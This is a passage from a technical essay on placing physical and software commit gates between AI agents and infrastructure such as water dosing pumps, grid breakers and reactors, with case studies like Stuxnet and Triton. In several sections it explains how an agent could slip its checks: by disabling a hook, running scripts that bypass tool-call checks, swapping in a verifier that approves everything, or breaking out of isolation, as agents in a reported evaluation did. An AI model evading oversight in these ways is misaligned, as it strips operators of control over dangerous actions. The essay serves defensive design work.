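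All of these safeguards are code rather than physical barriers or disconnection, and the main layer sits only one row below the prompt in the order of separation. The hook improves on a written instruction because the model can't override a refusal by generating more text. Tests in the project's suite of more than 2,200 confirm that a blocked call doesn't run, but they test the software as its developers wrote it. If an intruder disables the plugin that contains the hook, OpenClaw can send the same call without any check. The hook also checks only tool calls. If an agent has permission to run a script, the script might send its own commands to the pump's controller, and complete mediation would be lost.

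ElephantBroker's safeguards also depend on its settings. Its preset for research work leaves the constraints out of the prompt so that the agent can work without interruption. Its highest-level administrators can override any constraint set at a lower level. If an optional scanning library isn't installed, the system skips that scan and logs a warning. A gate for a pump should instead block the action when a check can't run, though skipping the scan may be reasonable for an office assistant.

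The design sets a minimum level of oversight for every kind of action, and later safety checks can raise that level but never lower it. This rule would suit the waterworks well, because an approval requirement for dose changes would stand even if every scan classified the command as harmless.

### Separate roles

An agent should not check its own work. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) builds a design around this principle. Each operation has a written contract that states its inputs, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and when to call a person. One agent proposes and carries out the operation, and a separate verifier checks the proposal before the action and the result afterwards.

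The verifier that checks structure, such as whether a record has the right fields, must be an ordinary deterministic program, not a language model. A forged instruction hidden in a maintenance report can't make such a program skip a step, because it doesn't interpret prose. A separate layer, which may use language models, handles questions of meaning, such as whether a request is harmful. ElBendary makes no guarantee about how well that layer works.

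The design deals directly with one of the shared dependencies, the configuration file. Each verifier accepts only the contract whose fingerprint its builders put into it. If somebody edits the waterworks' contract to allow 300 mg/l, the fingerprint no longer matches, the operation stops and a person receives an alert. The drawback is that engineers must rebuild and reinstall the verifier for every legitimate change, even one from 30 mg/l to 31.

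ElBendary supports the design with seven propositions, which he describes as correctness arguments rather than formal proofs. Three of them assume that no agent can alter the logs. An example about screening résumés illustrates the design but doesn't test it. He leaves a prototype and adversarial trials to future work.

A compromised agent could replace the real verifier with a substitute that carries the right fingerprint and approves everything. ElBendary's argument about replacing a verifier doesn't cover this case. ElBendary reasons that if the substitute uses a different contract, the fingerprints won't match, and if it uses the same contract and checks it properly, it does the same job as the original. Keeping the roles apart therefore protects the pump only if the agent also can't replace the verifier's program, which depends on where the program runs.

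### A gate in its own virtual machine

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got past the software isolation around them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) responds to such incidents with a design that assumes the agent has already taken over its own operating system. The agent runs in one virtual machine and the program that supervises it runs in another. A processor security feature designed by the chip company Arm blocks each machine from accessing the other's memory, and blocks the host computer's software from accessing either.

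The difference from more familiar arrangements is in what an intruder gains by taking over each part.

| Arrangement | What an intruder needs to control the gate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary host software separates the agent from the gate | Control of the host's operating system |
| The agent and the gate share one protected virtual machine | Control of that machine's operating system |
| Airlock: the agent and the gate have separate protected virtual machines | A flaw in the gate's own machine, the firmware or the processor |

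OpenClaw runs ElephantBroker's main hook. It was also the agent program in Airlock's tests, where it sat on the agent's side, in the part of the system that Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker controls completely.

The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. It can reach files and the network only through two channels to the gate's machine, which checks each request against a policy. The gate keeps the real passwords and keys. The agent gets fake ones, which the gate replaces with the real ones in requests it approves. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would still have no valid credentials.

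The design also uses attestation to guard against a substitute verifier. When a protected machine starts, the firmware calculates a fingerprint of its initial software and settings. It later includes the fingerprint in a signed statement, with a nonce to prevent reuse. The waterworks' approval software could require such a statement and sign a dose only if the fingerprint matched that of the gate engineers had tested. A gate that approved everything would have a different fingerprint. But the fingerprint describes the program at startup, and Abdollahi and colleagues note that it doesn't prove that nobody has compromised the program since.

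Airlock treats opening an encrypted web connection much as a commit gate treats a dose. Because a connection can't be undone, the gate first records the request in a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The ledger is on another company's servers, and the connection opens only after the ledger confirms the entry. An intruder who later takes over the gate can add false entries but can't erase the earlier ones. File operations don't wait for confirmation, so the last few seconds of their records could be lost.

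### What Airlock measured

Abdollahi and colleagues measured their system's speed and checked that its parts worked, but they argued that its isolation is secure without testing it. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm feature was available, so they checked the functions on an emulator and measured speed on an inexpensive circuit board that imitates the protection in software. Neither setup could show whether the real hardware would stop an attacker.

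In speed tests with the agent and supervisor in separate containers on one machine (a container is a set of processes that the operating system keeps apart from others), data moved between them at a rate within 13% of the rate without containers. With separate protected machines, the rate fell by 51 to 70%. This had little effect on how long the agent took to finish its tasks, because it spent most of its time waiting for the language model. Over 12 tasks, with six runs of each, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Recording every connection in the ledger raised it to 95 seconds, with an average wait of about a quarter of a second per connection. That delay would hardly matter for a dosing pump that starts a few times a day.

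The trusted part of the system is still large. Airlock's signalling feature adds only 629 lines to the firmware, but the gate's machine also runs a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor and the programs that handle files and network traffic. With that much code, it is hard to satisfy Anderson's rule that a reference monitor should be small enough to analyse thoroughly. Both machines also run the same version of Linux. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor and firmware faults, and denial-of-service attacks. They also don't claim to close every hidden channel from the agent to the host.

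Airlock is also not a commit gate by itself. Its network policy checks each request's destination and type. If the policy lets the agent contact the pump's controller, a command for 250 mg/l can pass as easily as one for 25. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude misuse of services that the agent has permission to use. To stop the overdose, the waterworks would have to run its own gate inside the protected machine, with the approval, the digest and the limit.

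They also suggest moving the checks onto a data processing unit, a programmable device that handles network and storage traffic separately from the main processor. Nvidia promotes this approach in a design called Sentry. The approach would take the gate off the agent's processor altogether, as long as the agent had no other route to the network or disk.

The waterworks can achieve most of this more simply, because its commit point is a contact on a wire rather than a connection inside a computer. It can put the gate on a small controller in the pump's panel, with its own password, and have a technician install updates on site. An agent that took over all of its server still could not change the gate's program over the network. The approval software needs the same separation from the agent's server. If it stayed there, an intruder could use the software's secret key to sign an approval for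 30 mg/l, and the gate in the panel would accept it.

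## Separate gates that fail together

Moving the commit gate to its own controller protects its program from an intruder on the agent's server. But the gate and the system it guards may still depend on the same flow meter, the same technician or the same mistaken idea about the plant. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats two safeguards at once. The shared fraction b in the earlier reliability formula quantifies such failures but doesn't identify their sources. A few well-known cases show where engineers can look for them.

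### Stuxnet and the recorded readings

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013) analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks. The earlier one targeted the system that protected the plant's thousands of gas centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors often broke. This system isolated failing centrifuges and released gas when the pressure rose too high.

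The malware took over the controllers that ran the protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose. The original protection program kept running, but it received only the recording, as did the operators' screens and the automatic alarms. The plant's three ways of noticing the danger all relied on readings from the same controllers. The plant also had separate devices for controlling pressure, but these had a data link to the infected controllers, and Langner believes the attackers interfered with them too.

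Langner says the recording did not hide the later attack, which changed the speed of the rotors, although many accounts say it did. The controller's normal program was not running then, so any screen that took the speed from the controller's memory would have shown the last value from before the attack. A stored valve reading that is ten minutes old has the same problem. The sound of the rotors did not pass through a controller, and Langner adds that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 if they had taken off their ear protection. Nobody outside the plant knows how many centrifuges either attack broke.

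A gate should have its own sensor on its own wire. The gate at the waterworks measures the flow of water just before the pump starts. If it took that reading from the controller, a faulty or compromised controller could report a normal flow when the real flow had halved and the dose had doubled. A second flow meter, connected only to the gate, would reveal the difference.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

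Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. No attacker was involved. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), traced part of the cause to the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but an automatic function called MCAS could act on a signal from just one of them. When that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

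The pilots could counter the movement with a switch. But each time they released it, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Every command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up until the crew could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface normally used to raise the nose. A message that should have warned them of a disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

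The sensor was one cause among several. The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concluded that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure" (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). It also criticized Boeing and the FAA for not treating MCAS as safety-critical. A waterworks could make the same mistake with a flow meter that it bought for billing and later connected to a gate.

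Boeing changed the software to use both sensors, to act only once per steep-angle event, and to stop before the pilots lose control. But when two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. This uncertainty matters less for a function that can safely stay off than for a pilot who still needs the right value. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, asked Boeing to consider a third sensor. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing decided against it, and EASA said adding one to the 737's old system architecture would take significant engineering effort.

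Boeing has instead proposed a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" (Federal Register, 2025) for the 737-10. A synthetic sensor calculates a quantity from other measurements, so it can be used to check the sensor that measures that quantity directly. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) claims that the new system makes erroneous air data less likely, but in June the company had not yet certified the aircraft.

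At the waterworks, leaving the pump off is safe as long as the reservoir lasts, so two flow meters are enough. If their readings differ by more than, say, 5%, the gate blocks the pump and staff find out why. A third meter would mainly reduce unnecessary blocks.

Two meters of the same type may still fail in the same way, for instance if silt from the same river coats both. It is safer to add a measurement based on a different physical principle. The waterworks could put the chemical store on a scale. The store should lose 10 kilograms an hour at a dose of 25 mg/l, and would lose 100 at 250 mg/l. Silt in the water pipe doesn't affect the scale. But the scale can't replace the flow meters, because it measures only the chemical. If the flow halved, a loss of 10 kilograms an hour would look correct even though the dose had doubled.

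### The key left in Triton's lock

According to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the Triton malware attacked the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017. It targeted the system's dedicated Triconex controllers, sold by Schneider Electric.

The separate hardware did not keep the intruders out. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a finding by the security company Dragos that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice. The controller also had a physical key switch, which somebody had left in the "program" position. That position allows an engineering workstation to reprogram the controller, as Schneider Electric explained in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*.

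In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Mostia (2018) pointed out that the plant's control and safety systems were also linked by shared engineering terminals. Mostia called this a lack of independence and blamed the position of the key on a lack of operational discipline.

The refinery shut down safely, but Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* warns that an attacker could reprogram a safety system not to respond to danger. The plant would still appear protected until a dangerous condition arose. Duplicate processors wouldn't help if the attacker loaded the same altered program into all of them. Langner similarly says that safety systems in general have redundancy that protects against faults but was never meant to withstand an attack.

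Schneider Electric advised its customers to isolate the safety controllers, their terminals and their network from the rest of the plant, and to remove the key whenever nobody was programming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in the "program" position. The waterworks could also wire the gate's switch so that turning it to "program" opens the pump's contact. If a technician forgot to turn the key back, the next batch would not start and somebody would notice.

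The general rule is that no one should be able to change the gate over a network. The valve's contact fully meets this rule because its circuit needs no network, but the commit gate needs one to receive commands and approvals. The waterworks can limit that connection to short messages in a fixed format and have technicians load new programs through a separate port that works only with the key. The program that reads the messages could still have a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

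People who visit isolated equipment can still carry malware to it. At Natanz, according to Langner, the attackers reached well-protected systems through contractors, who unknowingly brought the malware in on their own devices. If a technician at the waterworks uses one laptop to update both the controller and the gate, the laptop links them, though less often than a cable would. A laptop that connects only to the gate removes this link, but updates still have to reach that laptop from another source.

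### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

Even if the gate and the controller share no sensors, networks or laptops, their programmers may have misunderstood the task in the same way. For decades, software engineers hoped to prevent this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same requirements without talking to one another. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If each version is wrong once in a thousand runs and the versions fail independently, any given pair will both be wrong only once in a million runs.

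Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at universities in Virginia and California to each write a program that would use radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared every result with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

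Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But their failures coincided far more often than chance would predict. The expected numbers below are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

| Programs that failed on the same case | Cases observed | Cases expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 551 | About 126 |
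| 3 or more | 704 | Fewer than 1 |

In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found were in more than one program. In one task, a program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities still shared faults, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

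They cautioned that the result came from one problem, programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and students, some of whom had worked as programmers. They claimed that calculations which assume the versions fail independently may be too optimistic, and did not say that using several versions is useless.

### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment drew strong criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process instead of the disciplined one the technique requires. They also considered the problem too small to allow real diversity and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They said a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages had found hardly any identical faults.

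In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA team counted identical faults and did not test whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the UCLA programs had less room to differ than theirs did. As for quality, their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

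Their best evidence came from a later NASA-led study, which tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson say its development method closely resembled UCLA's. Knight and Kelly, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, both co-wrote the published version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991). The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson accepted this possibility but said nobody had shown it in a controlled experiment.

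The reply also shows that redundancy still helps when programs do not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed in 0.0007 of cases on average, and groups of three with majority voting failed in 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been roughly 0.000001.

A gate can block the pump whenever its checks disagree, so it doesn't need a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The waterworks could do the same with two gate programs written by different teams. The pump would then start wrongly only if both programs wrongly approved the same command. The gate would also block more valid commands, since an error in either program could stop one.

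Having different teams write the two programs helps less if both teams use the same method and work from the same document. Suppose the document sets a limit of 30 mg/l but doesn't mention that the flow can change during a batch. Both teams may then check the dose only once, at the start. A pump too small to deliver a large overdose differs more from the first program than a second program does, but it also depends on an assumption about the flow.

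Testing also cannot prove that two versions are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli argue this for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The usual target there is one critical failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### When the checker is an AI model

Cost used to be the main practical obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. Some designers also want a second language model to review the agent's commands while the plant is running. The second model helps only if it detects the first model's mistakes.

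Recent measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that pairs of models agreed substantially even on questions both got wrong. In the most extreme example, models from Google and the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The paper reports no known public connection between the two. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

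*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a group of models could correct one another. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. Even if each model had been wrong 30% of the time, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 70 million if their errors had been independent. Errors in the answer key may account for some of the 1.6%, but they could hardly explain such a large gap.

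*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) mainly argues that differences in how models produce their answers help predict which pairs of models will fail together. Its measure of joint failure counts both how often two models fail together and whether they give the same wrong answer. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers. Suppose model A answers correctly twice and wrongly chooses option C three times, while model B answers correctly three times and chooses C twice. Both are right in six pairs, which the measure leaves out. Both chose C in six of the remaining 19, so the score is 6/19, or 32%.

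None of these studies had one model check another's commands. On an exam with four options, two models can choose different wrong answers, and their disagreement gives a warning. A gate can only allow or refuse a command, so if the agent proposes a bad dose and the checker wrongly approves it, there is no disagreement to give a warning. The waterworks therefore needs to know how often the checker misses the errors that the agent makes.

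Suppose the agent proposes a bad dose once in 50 commands, and the checker wrongly approves one bad command in 50. If the errors are independent, one command in 2,500 is both bad and approved. If the checker shares half of the agent's misjudgements, that rises to one in 100, or 25 times as many. The waterworks could estimate the real rate at which the checker approves bad commands by testing it on the agent's past mistakes, but that wouldn't show how the checker handles new kinds of mistake.

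Like any gate, the checker needs its own account and its own updates. It should also take the water's flow and cloudiness from its own sensors. If it reads the agent's summary instead, a drifting intake sensor or a forged note in the maintenance log can mislead both models. Staff can add a check based on a different physical principle by testing the proposed dose on a small sample of river water before they approve it.

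Choosing a model from another developer follows the rule about different teams, but the Google and Writer example shows that models from different companies can still make the same errors. Choosing the two most accurate models may make their errors more correlated, although they also make fewer of them. A fixed program that compares the dose with a limit differs much more from the agent than a second language model does.

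An AI checker is therefore best used as an additional gate that can refuse an action. If the waterworks still requires a person's signature and keeps the limit of 30 mg/l, a checker that makes all the same errors as the agent adds little protection but doesn't remove any. The danger is that the person starts signing whatever the checker has passed.

### What the two contacts still share

The pump's two contacts do different jobs and get their signals from different places, but both are part of the same small installation, so their power, clock, wiring and maintenance are worth a separate check.

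A power cut is harmless because it opens both contacts, but a surge can weld both shut at once. Damaged insulation could also let stray current hold both closed after their signals stop. Separate fused supplies with their own surge protection reduce the risk, but lightning can still affect both supplies if they share a grid connection.

**Clock.** The gate needs a clock to reject expired commands, but the valve's direct circuit works without one, which is a good reason to keep the circuit. If the waterworks replaced it with timestamped readings sent over a network, both safeguards might use the same clock. If that clock stopped at 10:00, an old approval and an old valve reading would both still look current at 10:10.

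If two gates' contacts are side by side in one panel, a single piece of wire can bridge both. If their control cables run through the same duct, a digger or a leaking pipe can damage both. Separate panels and cable routes reduce these risks. EASA (2021) required new routes for the stabilizer's wiring bundles on the 737 MAX, among other changes.

**Maintenance crew.** One technician may test both contacts on the same day, with the same meter and the same misunderstanding of the instructions. A technician might also bridge both contacts to test the motor and forget to remove the wires. The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and neither the shop nor the installers noticed. The FAA's remedies included an independent final check at the repair stage and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service.

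The waterworks could have different people test the two contacts, six months apart. Each contact would still be tested once a year, but the two would no longer be due for testing at the same time. With the failure rates assumed earlier, staggering the tests reduces the average probability that independent failures have disabled both contacts from 0.000026 to 0.000016. A small utility with only one qualified technician could bring in an outsider for one of the tests.

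## Which infrastructure the scheme suits

The waterworks is easy to protect because its tank can hold a finished batch until staff have tested it, and its reservoir can supply the town while the pump stays off. Plants that lack one of these features benefit less from the scheme, and in some of them refusing an action can itself cause harm.

To judge whether the scheme suits an action, it helps to ask where the commit point is, what can serve as physical containment, how fast the action must be, and whether it is safe to refuse it. The answers can differ between two commands to the same machine, so the table compares actions rather than whole industries.

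| Action | Commit point | Possible physical containment | Time available | Is refusing safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing a batch of water | The pump's contact closes | Shut tank valve | Minutes to hours | Yes, while the reservoir lasts |
| Dosing a continuous flow | The controller accepts a new dose | A storage tank downstream | Minutes | Refusing a change often is; stopping disinfection is not |
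| Joining two live parts of a grid | The breaker's contacts meet | None during normal use | Seconds to minutes | Usually |
| Disconnecting a short circuit | The breaker's contacts part | None | About a tenth of a second | No |
| Feeding a chemical reactor | The feed valve opens | The vessel and an empty catch tank | Minutes | Yes |
| Cooling a chemical reactor | The cooling valve moves | The vessel and an empty catch tank | Seconds to minutes | No |
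| Letting a train proceed | The train can no longer stop before the signal | Points that divert it from the main line | Seconds to minutes | Nearly always |
| Raising a nuclear reactor's power | The control rods move | Containment building | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Cooling a reactor after shutdown | The pumps start or stop | Containment building | Seconds to hours | No |
| Adjusting data-centre cooling | The local controller accepts a set point | None for the heat | Minutes | Yes, if older controls take over |
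| Moving a scientific instrument | The control system accepts the command | Mechanical stops, beam shutters | Seconds to minutes | Usually |
| Changing network routes | A device installs the new rule | An unplugged control link | Minutes | Usually, except during an outage |
| Deleting a database | The provider erases the data | Offline backup | Days | Almost always |

### Closing a breaker and tripping one

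Suppose an agent at an electricity company proposes closing a breaker that joins two live parts of the grid. The voltage on each side rises and falls 50 times a second (60 in North America). If the two sides are out of step when the contacts meet, the surge between them can damage generators.

Engineers measure the mismatch as a phase angle. It is 0 degrees when both voltages peak together and 180 when one peaks as the other reaches its lowest point. If each side has voltage V, the voltage across the open contacts is 2V × sin(angle/2), which is 17% of V at 10 degrees and twice V at 180. If the two frequencies differ by only 0.1 hertz, the angle changes by 36 degrees every second, so it could be 0 when somebody signs an approval and 180 when the approval expires five seconds later.

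A synchronism-check relay solves this problem. It measures both sides of the breaker and lets it close only while the differences in voltage, frequency and angle are small. The relay permits closing but does not initiate it, and it works the same way whoever gave the command. The company can wire the commit gate's contact in series with the relay's, so that the breaker closes only with both an approval for that breaker and a safe angle at that moment.

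The relay, however, checks a condition and doesn't contain anything. Substations do have a physical barrier, the disconnector, which is a switch that leaves a visible gap in the circuit when open. Staff can open it and test the breaker without energizing the line. But the disconnector must be closed before the breaker can join the two parts of the grid, and current flows as soon as the breaker closes. Nothing holds the result of an error until somebody finds it, as the tank does.

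The scheme is poorly suited to tripping a breaker, which means opening it to clear a short circuit. On high-voltage lines, a protective relay and its breaker typically clear a fault in about 100 milliseconds. The three automated validators in He and Yu's prototype took 185 milliseconds, and a person would take far longer. A gate that blocks commands when it fails would also leave the short circuit connected if the gate lost power.

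The commit gate therefore doesn't belong in the circuit between the protective relay and the breaker. It should still check an agent's commands to open breakers, such as those sent before maintenance, because opening fifty breakers could black out a city even if opening one may be harmless. The breaker can have one input for the relay, which acts on its own sensors, and another for agent commands that come through the gate.

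### Water and chemicals in continuous flow

Many waterworks treat a continuous flow instead of batches, so a gate that refuses a change can either leave the disinfectant dose at 10 mg/l or stop the dosing pump, which leaves the water without disinfectant. Keeping the dose unchanged is usually the better default, although 10 mg/l may be too little after a storm.

A storage tank downstream provides some containment, but less than its size suggests. An 800-cubic-metre tank holds two hours' flow at 400 cubic metres an hour, but if incoming water mixes evenly with the rest, some of it reaches the outlet at once. If the tank starts at 10 mg/l and the dose jumps to 250 mg/l, the concentration at the outlet after t hours is 10 + 240 × (1 − e^(−t/2)), which passes the 30 mg/l limit in about ten minutes. Somebody, or an interlock with its own chemical sensor, must close the outlet before then. The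 safe state is a shut outlet and a stopped intake, with customers drawing on treated water stored elsewhere.

Chemical plants also have batches that they can hold and test. Refusing to open a reactor's feed valve is normally safe, but refusing to cool the reactor is not, because many reactions release heat and roughly double their speed for every 10-degree rise in temperature. The heat a cooling jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant, so heat can build up faster than the jacket removes it.

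A reactor might release 100 kilowatts of heat at 80°C, while coolant at 30°C removes 2 kilowatts for each degree of difference between them. At 80°C, the two rates balance. At 90°C, the reaction releases 200 kilowatts but the coolant removes only 120, so the reactor keeps getting hotter and the gap widens.

Engineers therefore choose a different default for each valve. If the compressed air that moves the valves fails, one spring shuts the feed valve and another opens the cooling valve. Likewise, a commit gate can hold the feed valve shut in cases of uncertainty, but it must never hold the cooling valve shut. If the cooling still fails, an empty catch tank connected to the reactor through a relief device can contain the reactor's contents.

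### Railway signals

Railways have used systems called interlockings to block unsafe commands for more than a century. Before a signal shows green, the interlocking confirms that the track ahead is clear, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are locked in position, and that no conflicting route is in use. It checks every request this way, so an unsafe request from an AI agent would normally cause a delay instead of a collision.

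A railway signal controlled by a traditional track circuit is red by default. A small current through the rails holds a relay in its energized position. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal behind the train turns red. A cut wire or a power failure has the same effect. The tank valve's direct circuit at the waterworks works on this principle too.

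The commit point comes some time after the signal turns green, because a signaller can still change it back while the approaching train has room to stop. A train's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, which is about 1.4 kilometres at 160 kilometres an hour and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared. If the train is closer than that, turning the signal red no longer protects the junction. The interlocking therefore keeps the points locked until the train has passed or has had time to stop.

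Railways also have physical containment. Some sidings have trap points at the exit. If a train passes a red signal there, the trap points derail it at low speed before it can reach the main line.

A railway interlocking does not check whether a route is authorised, so it would allow a safe route that sends a freight train to the wrong town. A commit gate could prevent that. Staff also need a procedure for moving a train past a red signal, because a train with a fire on board may need to leave a tunnel.

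### Nuclear plants after shutdown

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Refusing a command to raise the rods is therefore safe, and losing power produces the same result as a deliberate shutdown.

After a nuclear reactor shuts down, the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, at roughly 6 or 7% of full power immediately after shutdown, about 1% after an hour and about half a percent after a day. If a reactor produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

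A reactor's safe state includes a working cooling system. A commit gate could require approval for commands that raise power or reduce cooling, but not for those that start emergency pumps. The gate would not necessarily have helped at Three Mile Island, because the operators who cut the emergency flow also had the authority to approve the reduction.

### Data-centre cooling

AI has controlled cooling equipment for years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. A 2016 version only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself.

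Every five minutes, the new version read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best remaining ones against the operators' safety limits. The cloud software then sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again against its own limits. If the AI violated a safety constraint, control moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules.

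Google gave up some energy savings by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range. It reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

The local check enforces limits but doesn't verify that a person has approved each action. Requiring approval for a decision every five minutes would mean 288 approvals a day and bring back the work the operators wanted to avoid. It makes more sense for people to approve the permitted range and for the local controller to enforce it.

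Refusing an action is safe here because the ordinary controls keep cooling the building. A refusal that turned the cooling off would be unsafe. In a hall with 5,000 cubic metres of air and servers that give off 1 megawatt of heat, the temperature would rise about 10 degrees a minute if only the air absorbed it.

Later projects have kept this structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials by Luo and colleagues in two commercial buildings. Their agent chose targets for the existing controllers and handed control back when no available action was safe. *From Data to Valves* (2026) reports a system already operating in buildings that sets heating and cooling valves every five minutes within built-in safety limits. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), one method that corrects a model's proposed actions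 reduced temperature violations far more than adjusting its training rewards did.

Evidence from large data centres is limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% in one production data centre, but notes criticism that Google's 2016 claim of a 40% reduction lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites a trial in a tropical facility that saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load, and describes this kind of control as being at an early stage in production-scale data centres. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes that a liquid-cooling agent first run in "shadow mode", logging its decisions without carrying them out.

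### Agents at a scientific facility

Language-model agents already operate equipment at the Advanced Photon Source, a US government facility near Chicago that produces intense X-rays for experiments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, calculated the coordinates of its centre and made a single tool call, and ordinary software then carried out the scan.

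Du and colleagues advise treating such an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Instructions in its prompt don't count as a safety boundary. Limits on a motor's travel and speed, on exposure, and on the rate of commands belong in the device's firmware or in the control software shared by the instruments. If neither can enforce a limit, the tool's own code should block any request outside it.

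Du and colleagues also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, though they do not report having installed one. It would let the agent read a chosen set of the control system's variables and change only those a task requires. The restriction would apply to whichever agent program or script was running, and changing the agent's code would not remove it. Such a gateway limits which settings an agent may change, so it doesn't replace a commit gate.

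The facility uses a tool server called BAIT MCP, which sends every command through a queue server that has one slot for operations that move equipment. Readings run in the background and don't need the slot. If the agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the queue server refuses the command because the slot is occupied, regardless of the agent's judgement.

The protection covers only commands that go through the queue server. The queue server can't block a second program that writes directly to the control system or an operator who moves a motor by hand. For complete mediation, Du and colleagues would require every route that can move an instrument to use a common lock, preferably at the last point that all the routes share before the equipment. The lock would record who holds it and expire safely if the holder's program failed.

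BAIT MCP also has no step for human approval. Its commands take effect immediately, so the program that hosts the agent must ask the user for confirmation. Du and colleagues chose this because separate approval rules in every tool server could become inconsistent, and because the operator is already using the host program. But this puts the approval on the agent's side, so if somebody connects a host program without a confirmation step, the equipment moves without review.

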